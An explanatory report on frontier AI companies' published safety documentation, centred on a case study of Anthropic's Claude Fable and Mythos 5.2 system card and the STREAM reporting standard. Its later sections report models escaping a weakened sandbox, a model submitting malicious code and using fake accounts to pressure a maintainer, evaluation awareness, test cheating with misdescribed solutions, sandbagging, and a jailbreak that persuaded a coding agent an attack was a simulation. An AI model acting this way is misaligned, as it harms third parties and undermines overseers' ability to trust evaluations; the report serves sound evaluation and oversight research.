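# What frontier AI companies publish about model evaluation, abuse detection and societal impact

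## What frontier AI companies publish about their models

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a model as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best. Outsiders can use these models, but they mostly cannot see the training data, internal test results or records of other people's use. So most of what the public knows about a model's dangers, how often people abuse it and how it affects its users comes from documents its developer wrote. California law now requires companies to publish some of this information, though they began publishing most of it voluntarily.

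### The documents

The table lists the main kinds, with the names that the following sections use for them.

| Document | Who writes it | When it appears | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer, often with results from outside testers | With a new model | What can this model do, how did the developer test it, and what safeguards does it have? |
| Safety framework | The developer | As a standing policy, with revisions | Which abilities would be too dangerous without stronger protection? |
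| Risk report | The developer, sometimes with outside review | Every three to six months at Anthropic | How large is the risk from the company's models, given its safeguards? |
| Enforcement report | The developer, from the records of its trust-and-safety staff | Every six months at Anthropic | How many accounts did the company ban, and how many bans did it reverse? |
| Threat report | The company's own investigators | Irregularly | Who tried to misuse the model, and how? |
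| Usage study | Company researchers | Irregularly | What do people use the model for? |

Companies label these documents inconsistently. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards, Google published model cards, and Microsoft published "Transparency Notes" that serve much the same purpose. Meta had 22 system cards, but most explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank posts. Anthropic also has two safety frameworks. It describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and its Frontier Compliance Framework, from December 2025, as the one that meets legal requirements.

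Companies produce both enforcement reports and threat reports from their work catching abusers. Enforcement reports count all the accounts a company caught and banned but don't explain individual cases, while threat reports explain in detail a few cases chosen by the company.

### From model cards to a transparency hub

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, the forerunner of the system card, as a one- or two-page record to accompany every released model. Most of the nine authors worked at Google, and they presented the paper at a conference in January 2019. They were concerned about errors that affect some people more than others. Commercial face-recognition software had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, who then helped show that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.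 Documentation at the time would not have warned buyers about this. A model card would give the model's intended uses, the data used to test it, and its accuracy for each group and combination of groups. The paper's two examples were single-purpose models, one for detecting smiling faces and the other for detecting toxic comments.

Products rarely consist of one model with one job. In February 2022 Meta published a "system card" for the whole system that ranks posts in the Instagram feed. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains that the same image classifier might help remove harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another, so a card for the classifier alone leaves out what matters in both. OpenAI used the term for a generative model at about the same time. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* links to an earlier card for the preview of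 the image generator DALL·E 2. That preview began in April 2022, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022).

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, is already much like a current one. According to the card, OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts, in fields from chemistry to law, to probe the model for dangerous behaviour (a practice called red teaming). OpenAI examined both an early version with few safeguards and the version it launched. It also arranged for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and the conclusion was that it probably could not yet. OpenAI acknowledged that it had cherry-picked its examples and that its testers were mostly highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries.

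Later model cards sometimes disclosed less than earlier ones. *AI System Disclosures*, a review by the US government agency NTIA, reports that Meta broke down the training data by source in its card for the language model LLaMA, but mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data in the card for its successor, LLaMA 2. Google's card for its PaLM 2 model covered intended uses and limitations but gave little detail on training data. At the time of the review, Google had released no such document for Bard, the chat service that ran on PaLM 2.

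Companies first promised governments regular reports in July 2023, when seven of them agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the text. The sixth commitment is to publish a report for every significant new public release within the commitments' scope. The report should include the safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies could withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

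The July version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and everything else then on the market. Eight more companies joined in September, bringing the total to fifteen according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The September version, published as *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applies to any model more powerful than the signatory's own current best. A company whose models trailed GPT-4 would have had nothing to report under the July wording, but the September wording called for a report each time it surpassed its own best model. Neither version covered a smaller, cheaper model released after a company's flagship, however many people used it.

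Companies began publishing safety frameworks around the time they made these promises. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) dates its own Preparedness Framework to that December. The practice spread at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, committed each company to publishing its framework before the next summit, in France. Each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain how it chose them. It would not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

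The companies set those thresholds themselves, and their frameworks differ. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that twelve companies' policies cover accountability and nine cover how often to run tests.

Anthropic launched its Transparency Hub on 27 February 2025. One reason Anthropic (2025) gave was that a company might by then have signed several overlapping sets of commitments, each with its own reporting requirements. The site brought together the company's accounts of how it tests models, detects abuse and assesses effects on society. Alongside these, Anthropic published its first periodic figures on banned accounts, appeals, reversed bans, government requests for data, and reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US body that receives reports of child sexual abuse material. Anthropic also referred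 to the hub in answering several questions in a questionnaire from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation.

A single site is convenient, but some of its contents are stronger evidence than others. The counts of banned accounts are measurements over a stated period. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic introduces its list of risk assessment methods by saying it "may employ" them, so a reader has to check the system card to learn whether it used a given method on a given model.

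### How a test becomes a release decision

Testing for a dangerous ability begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's framework, under which the company tracks a capability only if someone can identify a causal pathway from it to severe harm. OpenAI divides the pathway for biological weapons into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release.

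Testers then need tasks that stand in for steps on the path, because they cannot ask anyone to build a weapon. They might ask the model to find the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, lists one system card that used troubleshooting questions drawn from real laboratory errors, along with tests by the outside group SecureBio. Such tasks are imperfect substitutes, because a model that can explain in writing why a culture died may not be much help to a novice doing the experiment.

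The next step is elicitation, in which testers try to bring out the most the model can do, for instance by giving it tools and repeated attempts, or by fine-tuning it (training it a little further) so that it stops refusing. If they make little effort, the model looks safer than it is. They also need to test a version without safeguards, because they can't learn from a refusal what the model could do for someone who found a way around it. They need to test the version with safeguards separately, since that is the one the public gets.

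A score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. A model's high score on a virology exam is alarming if practising virologists score lower, but much less so if any student with a search engine can match it. Some developers compare the model with experts. Others run uplift studies, which compare people who attempt a task with the model to people who attempt it without.

The company then compares the results with the capability threshold in its framework. Some developers also set a lower "alert threshold" to warn them before a model reaches the main threshold. The comparison usually takes judgement and draws on more than test scores. In a sample framework by METR, the company also weighs its threat model and the likely scale and probability of the harm.

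If the model has crossed the threshold, the framework calls for stronger safeguards, such as classifiers that block certain requests, limits on who gets access, or better protection of the model's weights against theft. Finally, the company itself judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model.

A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has shown that it can do it, but failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may not have found the right prompt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability and that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. Some developers have admitted this about their own biological, chemical or cyber results.

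### Sensitivity, specificity, base rate and precision

Much of what companies publish about abuse and users' wellbeing depends on classifiers, programs that sort messages or accounts by whether they show a particular behaviour. Four quantities describe how far to trust a classifier's results.

- Sensitivity is the share of the cases that really show the behaviour which the classifier flags.
- Specificity is the share of the cases that do not show it which the classifier correctly leaves alone.
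- The base rate is the share of all cases, flagged or not, that really show the behaviour.
- Precision is the share of the flagged cases that really show it.

Precision follows from the other three:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator is the correct flags as a share of all cases, and the denominator adds the false alarms. When the behaviour is rare, so many cases lack it that even a small error rate among them can produce more false flags than correct ones. A classifier can therefore have high sensitivity and high specificity and still be wrong about most of the cases it flags.

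Developers also choose the balance between missed cases and false alarms. A classifier typically produces a score, and the developer sets the cut-off above which a message is flagged. A lower cut-off catches more real cases but raises more false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to include these decision thresholds. Sensitivity is the hardest of the four to establish in live use, because somebody has to search the unflagged messages for cases the classifier missed.

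### Evaluation, impact assessment and audit

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. They use "verification" more narrowly, for checking whether a particular claim is true, and call both "assessment". They define an audit as a systematic examination by a qualified party that gives others assurance that a company's claims are accurate or that the company meets a standard. For frontier AI, they want the auditor to be a third party with deep access to non-public information.

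An impact assessment is a structured judgement, made before a decision, about who a system may affect, how, and what someone will do about it. Sidhpurwala and colleagues mention that ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires one, and that a system card's section on limitations can inform it. For a model that ranks job applicants, testing whether it scores identical CVs differently under different names is an evaluation. An employer does an impact assessment by working out, before buying the model, which applicants could lose by it and how they could appeal. An auditor would check that the developer ran the name test as described and that the result meets whatever standard applies.

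Nearly all the documents in the table are first-party evidence, meaning that the developer measured its own product and chose what to publish. Brundage and colleagues see a trade-off between access and independence. Company staff have the best access, but they also have an interest in the answer, and a safety team can come under pressure before a launch to narrow its questions or sign off early. Outsiders are more independent but usually see too little. Several of the paper's authors work at organisations whose work is assessing AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the case for more auditing. Past results do support that case. The British and American government testing institutes found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them.

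The conflict of interest weakens some claims in a company's report more than others. Readers have little reason to suspect exaggeration when a developer writes that it could not rule out a dangerous capability, because that admission is commercially awkward. A finding that the risk is low deserves more questions about how hard the testers tried and whether the company left out anything unfavourable. A long report does not necessarily answer those questions, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standardising such reports, warns that developers may present complete documentation as proof of a rigorous test.

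Naming an outside evaluator in a system card does not show that the testing was independent, because the developer can influence when the test happens, what it covers and whether the results appear. The value of the test also depends on what the evaluators were allowed to see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a range of access levels. With minimal access, the company tells evaluators about its internal tests, and they have to take its word. With comprehensive access, they receive the full reports and red-teaming transcripts and can check for faulty methods or misleading results themselves. Companies have reason to hesitate, since a transcript about biology may contain hazardous information. The paper suggests redaction and non-disclosure agreements, though such agreements can also limit what evaluators may tell the public.

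## How Anthropic reports pre-release tests: the Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 system card

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, its most powerful models, on 9 November 2026 and published a system card for the pair. The card covers biological and cyber risks, the automation of AI research, safeguards against misuse, and the model's own conduct. Anthropic used different methods to test biology, hacking skill and rule-breaking, and needed a different kind of judgement to draw a conclusion from each result.

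### One model, two sets of safeguards

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, which allow the company to offer it to everyone. Organisations that want Mythos have to apply through one of two vetting programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

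Anthropic first described this arrangement in its *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It addresses the problem that attackers and defenders want much the same help. A security engineer may ask a model to find a flaw in a web server in order to repair it, and a criminal can type the same request. A safeguard classifier receives the request but little information about the person who sent it. If Anthropic blocked all such requests, security firms and vaccine laboratories would lose a useful tool, and if it blocked none, anyone could get help with an attack. Vetting customers gives the company information that the classifier doesn't have.

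Fable's blocks cover penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses), writing code that exploits a flaw, and most biology research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Older models answer the blocked requests instead, Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for biology. Anthropic's enterprise customers can use Mythos without joining the cybersecurity vetting programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities.

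Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than its predecessor, with a larger drop in cybersecurity (about 60%) than in biology (about 40%). The company maintains that the safeguards are as robust as before, but the number of blocks can't show whether they are. Anthropic may have made its classifiers more specific, so that they stop fewer harmless requests, or it may have raised the cut-off for blocking, which would also let through more of the dangerous ones. The first explanation is plausible, because in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, Anthropic described choosing a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) while it worked to reduce false positives. Evidence of robustness has to come from people trying to get past the classifiers.

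Readers therefore need to check which configuration a result describes. Tests of what the model can do cover the underlying model, usually with safeguards off, while tests of the classifiers cover only Fable. Results on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend, should apply to both Fable and Mythos. Anthropic reasoned this way in June, when it expected Fable 5 to be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because the two shared a model. The labels are easy to mix up, and two days after publishing the June card, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on charts in several sections.

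### Biology: two days of work with the model

Anthropic's safety framework has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making existing weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making novel ones. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and it concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

To test for CB-2, Anthropic gave teams of experts the model and up to 16 hours to work on an open-ended problem. A quiz would not test this very well, because there is no answer key for a weapon that doesn't exist. A person trying to invent one would also need to form a plan, judge whether it was new, and notice which details would make it fail. One scenario involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They are safer to use in an exercise than viruses that infect people, but working with them requires some of the same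 skills. The other scenario involved rare earths, a group of metals. Graders scored the teams' reports on several qualities, including whether the plan was feasible.

The blogger thezvi quotes the card's main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, and 14 of 16 said the same in the rare-earth scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. A team of phage experts wrote the report with the best overall score, but no report from this exercise or earlier ones had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

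Time saved and feasibility measure different things, and feasibility matters more for CB-2. If the graders are right, the model compressed three weeks of work into two days, and their estimate was nearly double the one for a model released seven weeks earlier. But someone who gets an unworkable design for a novel weapon in two days rather than three weeks has gained little.

Anthropic's description of the model's mistakes supports this reading. Anthropic found the model highly capable at literature review and computational analysis, but also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". Mythos 5.2 cited papers with only a shallow connection to the problem, overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work, and was poor at telling which technical details mattered most. An expert could catch some of these mistakes, but the expert would then be supplying the judgment, which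 is the scarce skill.

Anthropic had used the same argument in the Opus 5.5 card, where it wrote that the model had not improved on several weaknesses that the company considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1, and that these limited its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic held its judgement about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

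The evidence also has some weaknesses. Participants were guessing what they could have done without the model, just after relying on it for two days, and the graders were estimating too. An uplift study would measure the model's effect instead, but it would be expensive to run with experts, and 16 hours is probably too short for a fair comparison if the work really takes 15 days. Still, when nearly everyone in a small group calls a task impossible without the model, the result reflects their impressions as much as the model's effect.

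The low feasibility scores are a more awkward problem. Teams reported significant operational trouble, which Anthropic attributed partly to the products and tools they used to access the model, and not necessarily to the model. Better software could remove those obstacles without any change to the model. If the obstacles held the teams back, the exercise underestimated what a well-equipped group could do. Poor judgement about novelty is harder to fix with better software, which may be why the card gives it so much space. thezvi, a frequent critic of Anthropic's reasoning about risk, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

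### Cyber: finding flaws that people already know about

The most prominent cyber result is from a test called CVE Rediscovery, named after Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue of software flaws. Anthropic measured how many of 1,829 published vulnerabilities each model could find for itself. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%.

When a test uses published flaws, the tester has a list of correct answers and can calculate the share the model found. If a model reports a new flaw, a specialist has to work out whether it is real, and nobody knows how many others the model missed.

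News reports described the improvement as 10.2%, which is the relative increase from 81.3% to 89.6%. The increase is also 8.3 percentage points, or about 150 more vulnerabilities found. The number missed fell by about 44%, from roughly 340 with Opus 5.5 to roughly 190 with Mythos 5.2. All three descriptions are correct, and a company can choose whichever suits it. The number missed is probably the most informative, because a success rate near 90% has little room left to rise.

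The test uses published vulnerabilities, so a model may be partly remembering what it read about them during training. This affects absolute scores more than comparisons between models, although a model with more recent training data will have seen more of the catalogue.

Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) points out a footnote in which Anthropic qualified the result, placing the model's cyber capability roughly level with that of Opus 5.5 on its other evaluations. The launch announcement therefore gave most prominence to a test on which the new model did unusually well. That is normal in an announcement, but a reader who saw only the 10.2% would overestimate how much more dangerous the model was than its predecessor.

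Some outside evidence suggests a real advance at finding flaws. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, reported that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery figures in successive scans of Mozilla's Firefox browser. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. The flaws were previously unknown ones in working software, so Mythos can't have found them from memory. But both reports come from organisations whose comments Anthropic chose to publish.

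Finding a flaw is an early step in an attack. To reach Tier 2, Anthropic's higher cyber threshold, a model must be able to run cyber operations completely on its own, develop new offensive capabilities, and adapt to keep its access to a system. CVE Rediscovery doesn't test any of these abilities directly, but other evaluations in the card come closer. According to thezvi, Mythos 5.2 nearly reached the maximum score on ExploitBench, made substantial progress on CyScenarioBench, and solved 341 of ExploitGym's 869 tasks, some of which are unsolvable. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached Tier 2.

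The ExploitGym figure is hard to interpret. It is 39% of all the tasks, but would be 78% of the solvable ones if half the tasks had no solution. ExploitBench can't distinguish the next model from this one if both score close to the maximum. Anthropic will need harder tests to support the same conclusion next time, because the current ones have little room left to measure improvement in the skills that lead up to Tier 2.

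### Sandbox scenarios

Biology and cyber tests measure what a person could do with the model. Anthropic also tests what the model does when its instructions conflict with its restrictions. In one such test, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a computing environment meant to stop a program from reaching anything outside, and ran the model through more than 1,800 scenarios. The model could solve most of them only by escaping, and in those cases the acceptable response was to leave the task unfinished.

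Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios. The rate was 39% for Mythos 5, from June, and 21% for Mythos 5.1, from September. It had already fallen to 3.3% with Opus 5.5. The difference between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is about four scenarios in 1,800, too small to show that either behaves better, but the drop from Mythos 5 is far too large to be chance.

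Anthropic designed the scenarios to tempt the model into breaking rules, and most real tasks have a legitimate solution, so these rates don't measure how often it breaks rules in ordinary use. The test is better suited to comparing models, and it shows a large improvement in Anthropic's models over five months. Anthropic assessed the overall risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low.

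Anthropic has used a rating lower than "low". In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it described raising its assessment of alignment risk to low after incidents during cyber evaluations. One incident that year, in a test by the British government, reached people who were not involved in the test.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards for an evaluation. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute published its account in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and found that no harm had resulted. Anthropic's account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), came out the same month and called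 the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Some of this happened because the test ran without the classifiers that a customer using Fable would have faced. But that doesn't explain why the model deceived a maintainer, since removing a filter on hacking requests shouldn't by itself make a model willing to do that.

The institute tested whether Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the scenario was an exercise. It replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall. Yet when the institute asked separately about such an attack, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful. A test that only asked the model for its opinion would therefore have missed the problem.

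The incident also shows the limits of the automated assessment that Anthropic had published a month earlier, when it launched Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic reported that the model's level of misaligned behaviour, which it defined to include deception, was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. An average over many simulated conversations can be accurate and still give little warning of what a model will do in a long task with internet access and a goal it can't reach honestly.

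Newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute ran the scenario with them. Statements that they were being tested also appeared more often in their output. It is difficult to know how much of the first result was due to the second.

### Test awareness

A model that recognises or suspects it is being tested shows what researchers usually call evaluation awareness. This awareness may appear in what the model writes, or only in its internal activity, which researchers can partly read with interpretability tools. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 both voiced such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

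The card also includes a measure of evaluation awareness based on the model's internal activity. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with interpretability tools examines an automated auditor's conversations with the model, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the investigator found no sign that the model was treating the situation as a test, 2 to 5 means the signs were weak or unconnected to anything the model did, and 6 or more means they were connected to a concrete choice or action. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts.

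The table shows that measure alongside the rates from the sandbox test. A dash means one of the two sets of results has no figure for that model.

| Model | Went outside the sandbox | Test awareness linked to a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | – |
| Opus 5 | – | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | – |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 have almost the same test-awareness score, but Mythos 5.1 went outside the sandbox more than six times as often. This suggests that test awareness doesn't fully explain the improvement. If models had only learned to behave when they noticed a test, those with similar awareness should leave the sandbox about equally often. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Anthropic measured awareness in a different set of conversations, and a model may recognise a weakened sandbox much more easily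 than a simulated chat.

The concern is at least a year old. In its September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model generally behaved unusually well after recognising a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* puts the rate at which the model openly called out its testers or refused to answer at about 13%. Anthropic's researchers found and suppressed the internal patterns associated with fake or suspicious material. The model then mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more, but it remained at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. The researchers concluded that awareness of being tested accounted for part of the improvement. They suspected a fairly innocent mechanism, in which noticing a test makes the model's ethical principles more salient to it, but they could not rule out that this awareness had lowered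 the measured rates of deception.

cheema wanted this sort of evidence for Mythos 5.2 and did not find it. The 43% measures how often awareness affected a choice, but not whether the model then behaved better or worse, or by how much. A model that suspects a test might follow the rules more carefully, or it might decide that nothing real is at stake. Mediasat reports that in August 2026 hackers convinced the coding agent Cursor that a break-in was only a simulation, and used it to attack seven companies. Readers can't tell from the card whether correcting the 3.1% for test awareness would raise or lower it.

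*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment in which models attempted a coding task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. They then repeated it with one sentence added at the start, stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The added sentence reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

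In the same experiment, Fable 5.2 still cheated less than Fable 5.1 without the added sentence. Some of that gap may come from tests that Fable 5.2 recognised unprompted, but it is consistent with a real improvement that test awareness exaggerates. On a wider set of tasks that tempted models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But when peralice tried a flawed task from an ordinary coding benchmark, Fable 5.2 exploited the flaw. In some other attempts, it misdescribed its own solution so convincingly that peralice at first blamed the grading software. These results suggest that Fable 5.2 mostly avoids cheating when a task looks designed to tempt it, but the work took a couple of days and used one task for the main comparison, and peralice calls it very tentative.

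Test awareness threatens some results in the card more than others. In tests of ability, a model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic has considered two possible motives, a reluctance to behave dishonestly and a desire to improve the model's chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. A model that finds 89.6% of known vulnerabilities can't be hiding much ability on that test. In the biology exercise, experts worked with the model for many hours on a substantial problem, which probably resembles real use more than a short scripted scenario does, though a model could still withhold its best ideas. Test awareness threatens the sandbox result most, because a model can get a good score there just by holding back.

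Anthropic has tried to make its tests harder to recognise by basing scenarios on transcripts of its own staff's work and giving them realistic infrastructure. It also monitors the model during training and reviews transcripts of its use inside the company. These reviews help because the model is doing real work, so there may be nothing artificial for it to notice. But they mostly cover what Anthropic's employees ask for, and a rare failure may not turn up before release. Interpretability research can reveal something the model never wrote down, as it did with Sonnet 4.5, although the tools capture only part of what happens inside a model. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

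The remaining evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, METR and an evaluator called Frontier Design, which all tested the underlying model before release. A suspicious model can recognise outside tests too. They are more useful as a check on Anthropic's methods, because outsiders design different scenarios and have less reason to hope for a good result. However, METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Testing a more capable version errs on the side of caution when measuring dangerous abilities, but results about conduct may not apply to the released version.

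### What would have crossed a threshold?

thezvi accepts Anthropic's decision on biology but objects to how the company reached it. In the biology exercise the numbers went up, and Anthropic judged that they had not gone up enough, without explaining what number would have been. The same goes for cyber, where one benchmark is close to its maximum and Tier 2 is still supposedly out of reach. If Anthropic can always decide afterwards that a result falls short, the threshold doesn't constrain it much. thezvi doubts that this method would give advance warning of the model that finally makes the difference.

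The objection is stronger because the cards build on each other. Anthropic justified its decision on Opus 5.5 partly by how little that model differed from Mythos 5.1, released three weeks before. Mythos 5.2 followed seven weeks later, and thezvi judged it another modest improvement. On alignment, the new card starts from the argument in the August risk report and describes what has changed since. This saves readers from rereading a long document every few weeks, but because each model is compared with the one before, small changes can add up to a large one without any of them looking decisive. Anthropic also changed the standard in August, when it updated its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

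Anthropic defends relying on judgement on the grounds that CB-2 concerns whether a model can stand in for rare experts, which no single score can show. The estimate of time saved nearly doubled between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. If Anthropic had fixed a limit of ten working days in advance, Mythos 5.2 would have crossed it while still producing plans that graders considered unworkable. A limit on a benchmark score could also miss a capable model that did poorly because of clumsy tools. Anthropic instead uses a range of tests to judge whether the model has a weakness serious enough to prevent the harm. It considered poor judgement about novelty and technical detail such a weakness.

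This is a reasonable way to decide about one model, but it works less well as a rule that outsiders can hold Anthropic to, because they have to trust the company to recognise when the weakness has gone. Anthropic could be more specific without reducing the decision to one number, using results already in the card. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and graders keep finding the same failures of judgement. Before the next exercise, Anthropic could announce that several reports above a certain feasibility score, from teams whose graders no longer saw those failures, would count as reaching CB-2. It could still decide otherwise, but it would have to publish its reason. An equivalent rule for cyber is harder to write, and thezvi says the tests need to be better but admits to not knowing where the line should go.

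Anthropic's threshold for AI research includes a number, a doubling of the pace of progress. Critics still disputed the company's judgement that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, but they could compare an outside estimate with that number and explain exactly where they thought Anthropic was wrong. Critics who disagreed with Anthropic on biology would have no comparable figure to point to.

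## Biological-risk tests at three companies, measured against a reporting standard

thezvi objected to Anthropic's biology decision because outsiders could not tell what result would have changed it. Researchers had made that question part of a reporting standard more than a year earlier. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, listed what a company should publish about its chemical and biological tests so that outsiders can interpret the scores. Two months later, three of the standard's eight authors used it to compare reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

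### What the standard covers

STREAM has authors from METR, Stanford, the policy institute GovAI, and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, as well as one independent author. Twenty-three experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies commented on it. METR and SecureBio evaluate models themselves, so they know what testers can reasonably report, but they also have an interest in companies taking evaluation more seriously.

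The first version of STREAM has 28 items in six groups. It applies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. It does not cover uplift studies, red teaming, or exercises like Anthropic's two-day sessions with expert teams.

| Group | Items | An example | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | A sample question and answer | A test of "weapons knowledge" could ask for textbook facts or for a detailed plan. |
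| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions | On a 20-question test, one more correct answer adds five points. |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The prompts, tools and computing effort | A low score may mean that the testers didn't try very hard. |
| Model performance | 3 | The number of runs and the margin of error | Models answer differently on different tries, so a small gain may be luck. |
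| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts scored | A score of 60% could be far below the experts or far above them. |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What result would have led to another conclusion | Otherwise a company can explain away any score after seeing it. |

Companies should also explain what readers can conclude from a score. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which people with an undergraduate science degree score 60%. A score below 60% is strong evidence that a model can't give expert help in a real laboratory, because the work there is harder than the test. A score above 60% is only weak evidence that it can, and the company would have to test further. Under the standard, the company must also state whether it chose the 60% threshold before or after it ran the test.

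A report earns one point for meeting an item, half a point for meeting it partly, and nothing otherwise. The information has to be in the report itself. If expert scores for a benchmark appear only in its creators' separate paper, the report gets no credit for them. This rule is strict, but few readers of a system card will look up a dozen other papers.

STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a high score doesn't mean that the model is safe, or even that the testing was good. A company could get full marks for a badly designed test, as long as it gave readers enough detail to see the flaws.

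### Three reports from 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so they could not have followed it. The three reports were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no report for their flagship model, or one with too little on biology to compare.

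For most tests, two of the researchers scored every item separately and wrote down their reasons, and then all three met to settle disagreements. For Gemini, only one researcher did the initial scoring. Before finalising the results, the researchers sent them to each company's safety team and considered any objections. All three had helped write STREAM, so their study isn't an independent check of whether the standard includes the right items.

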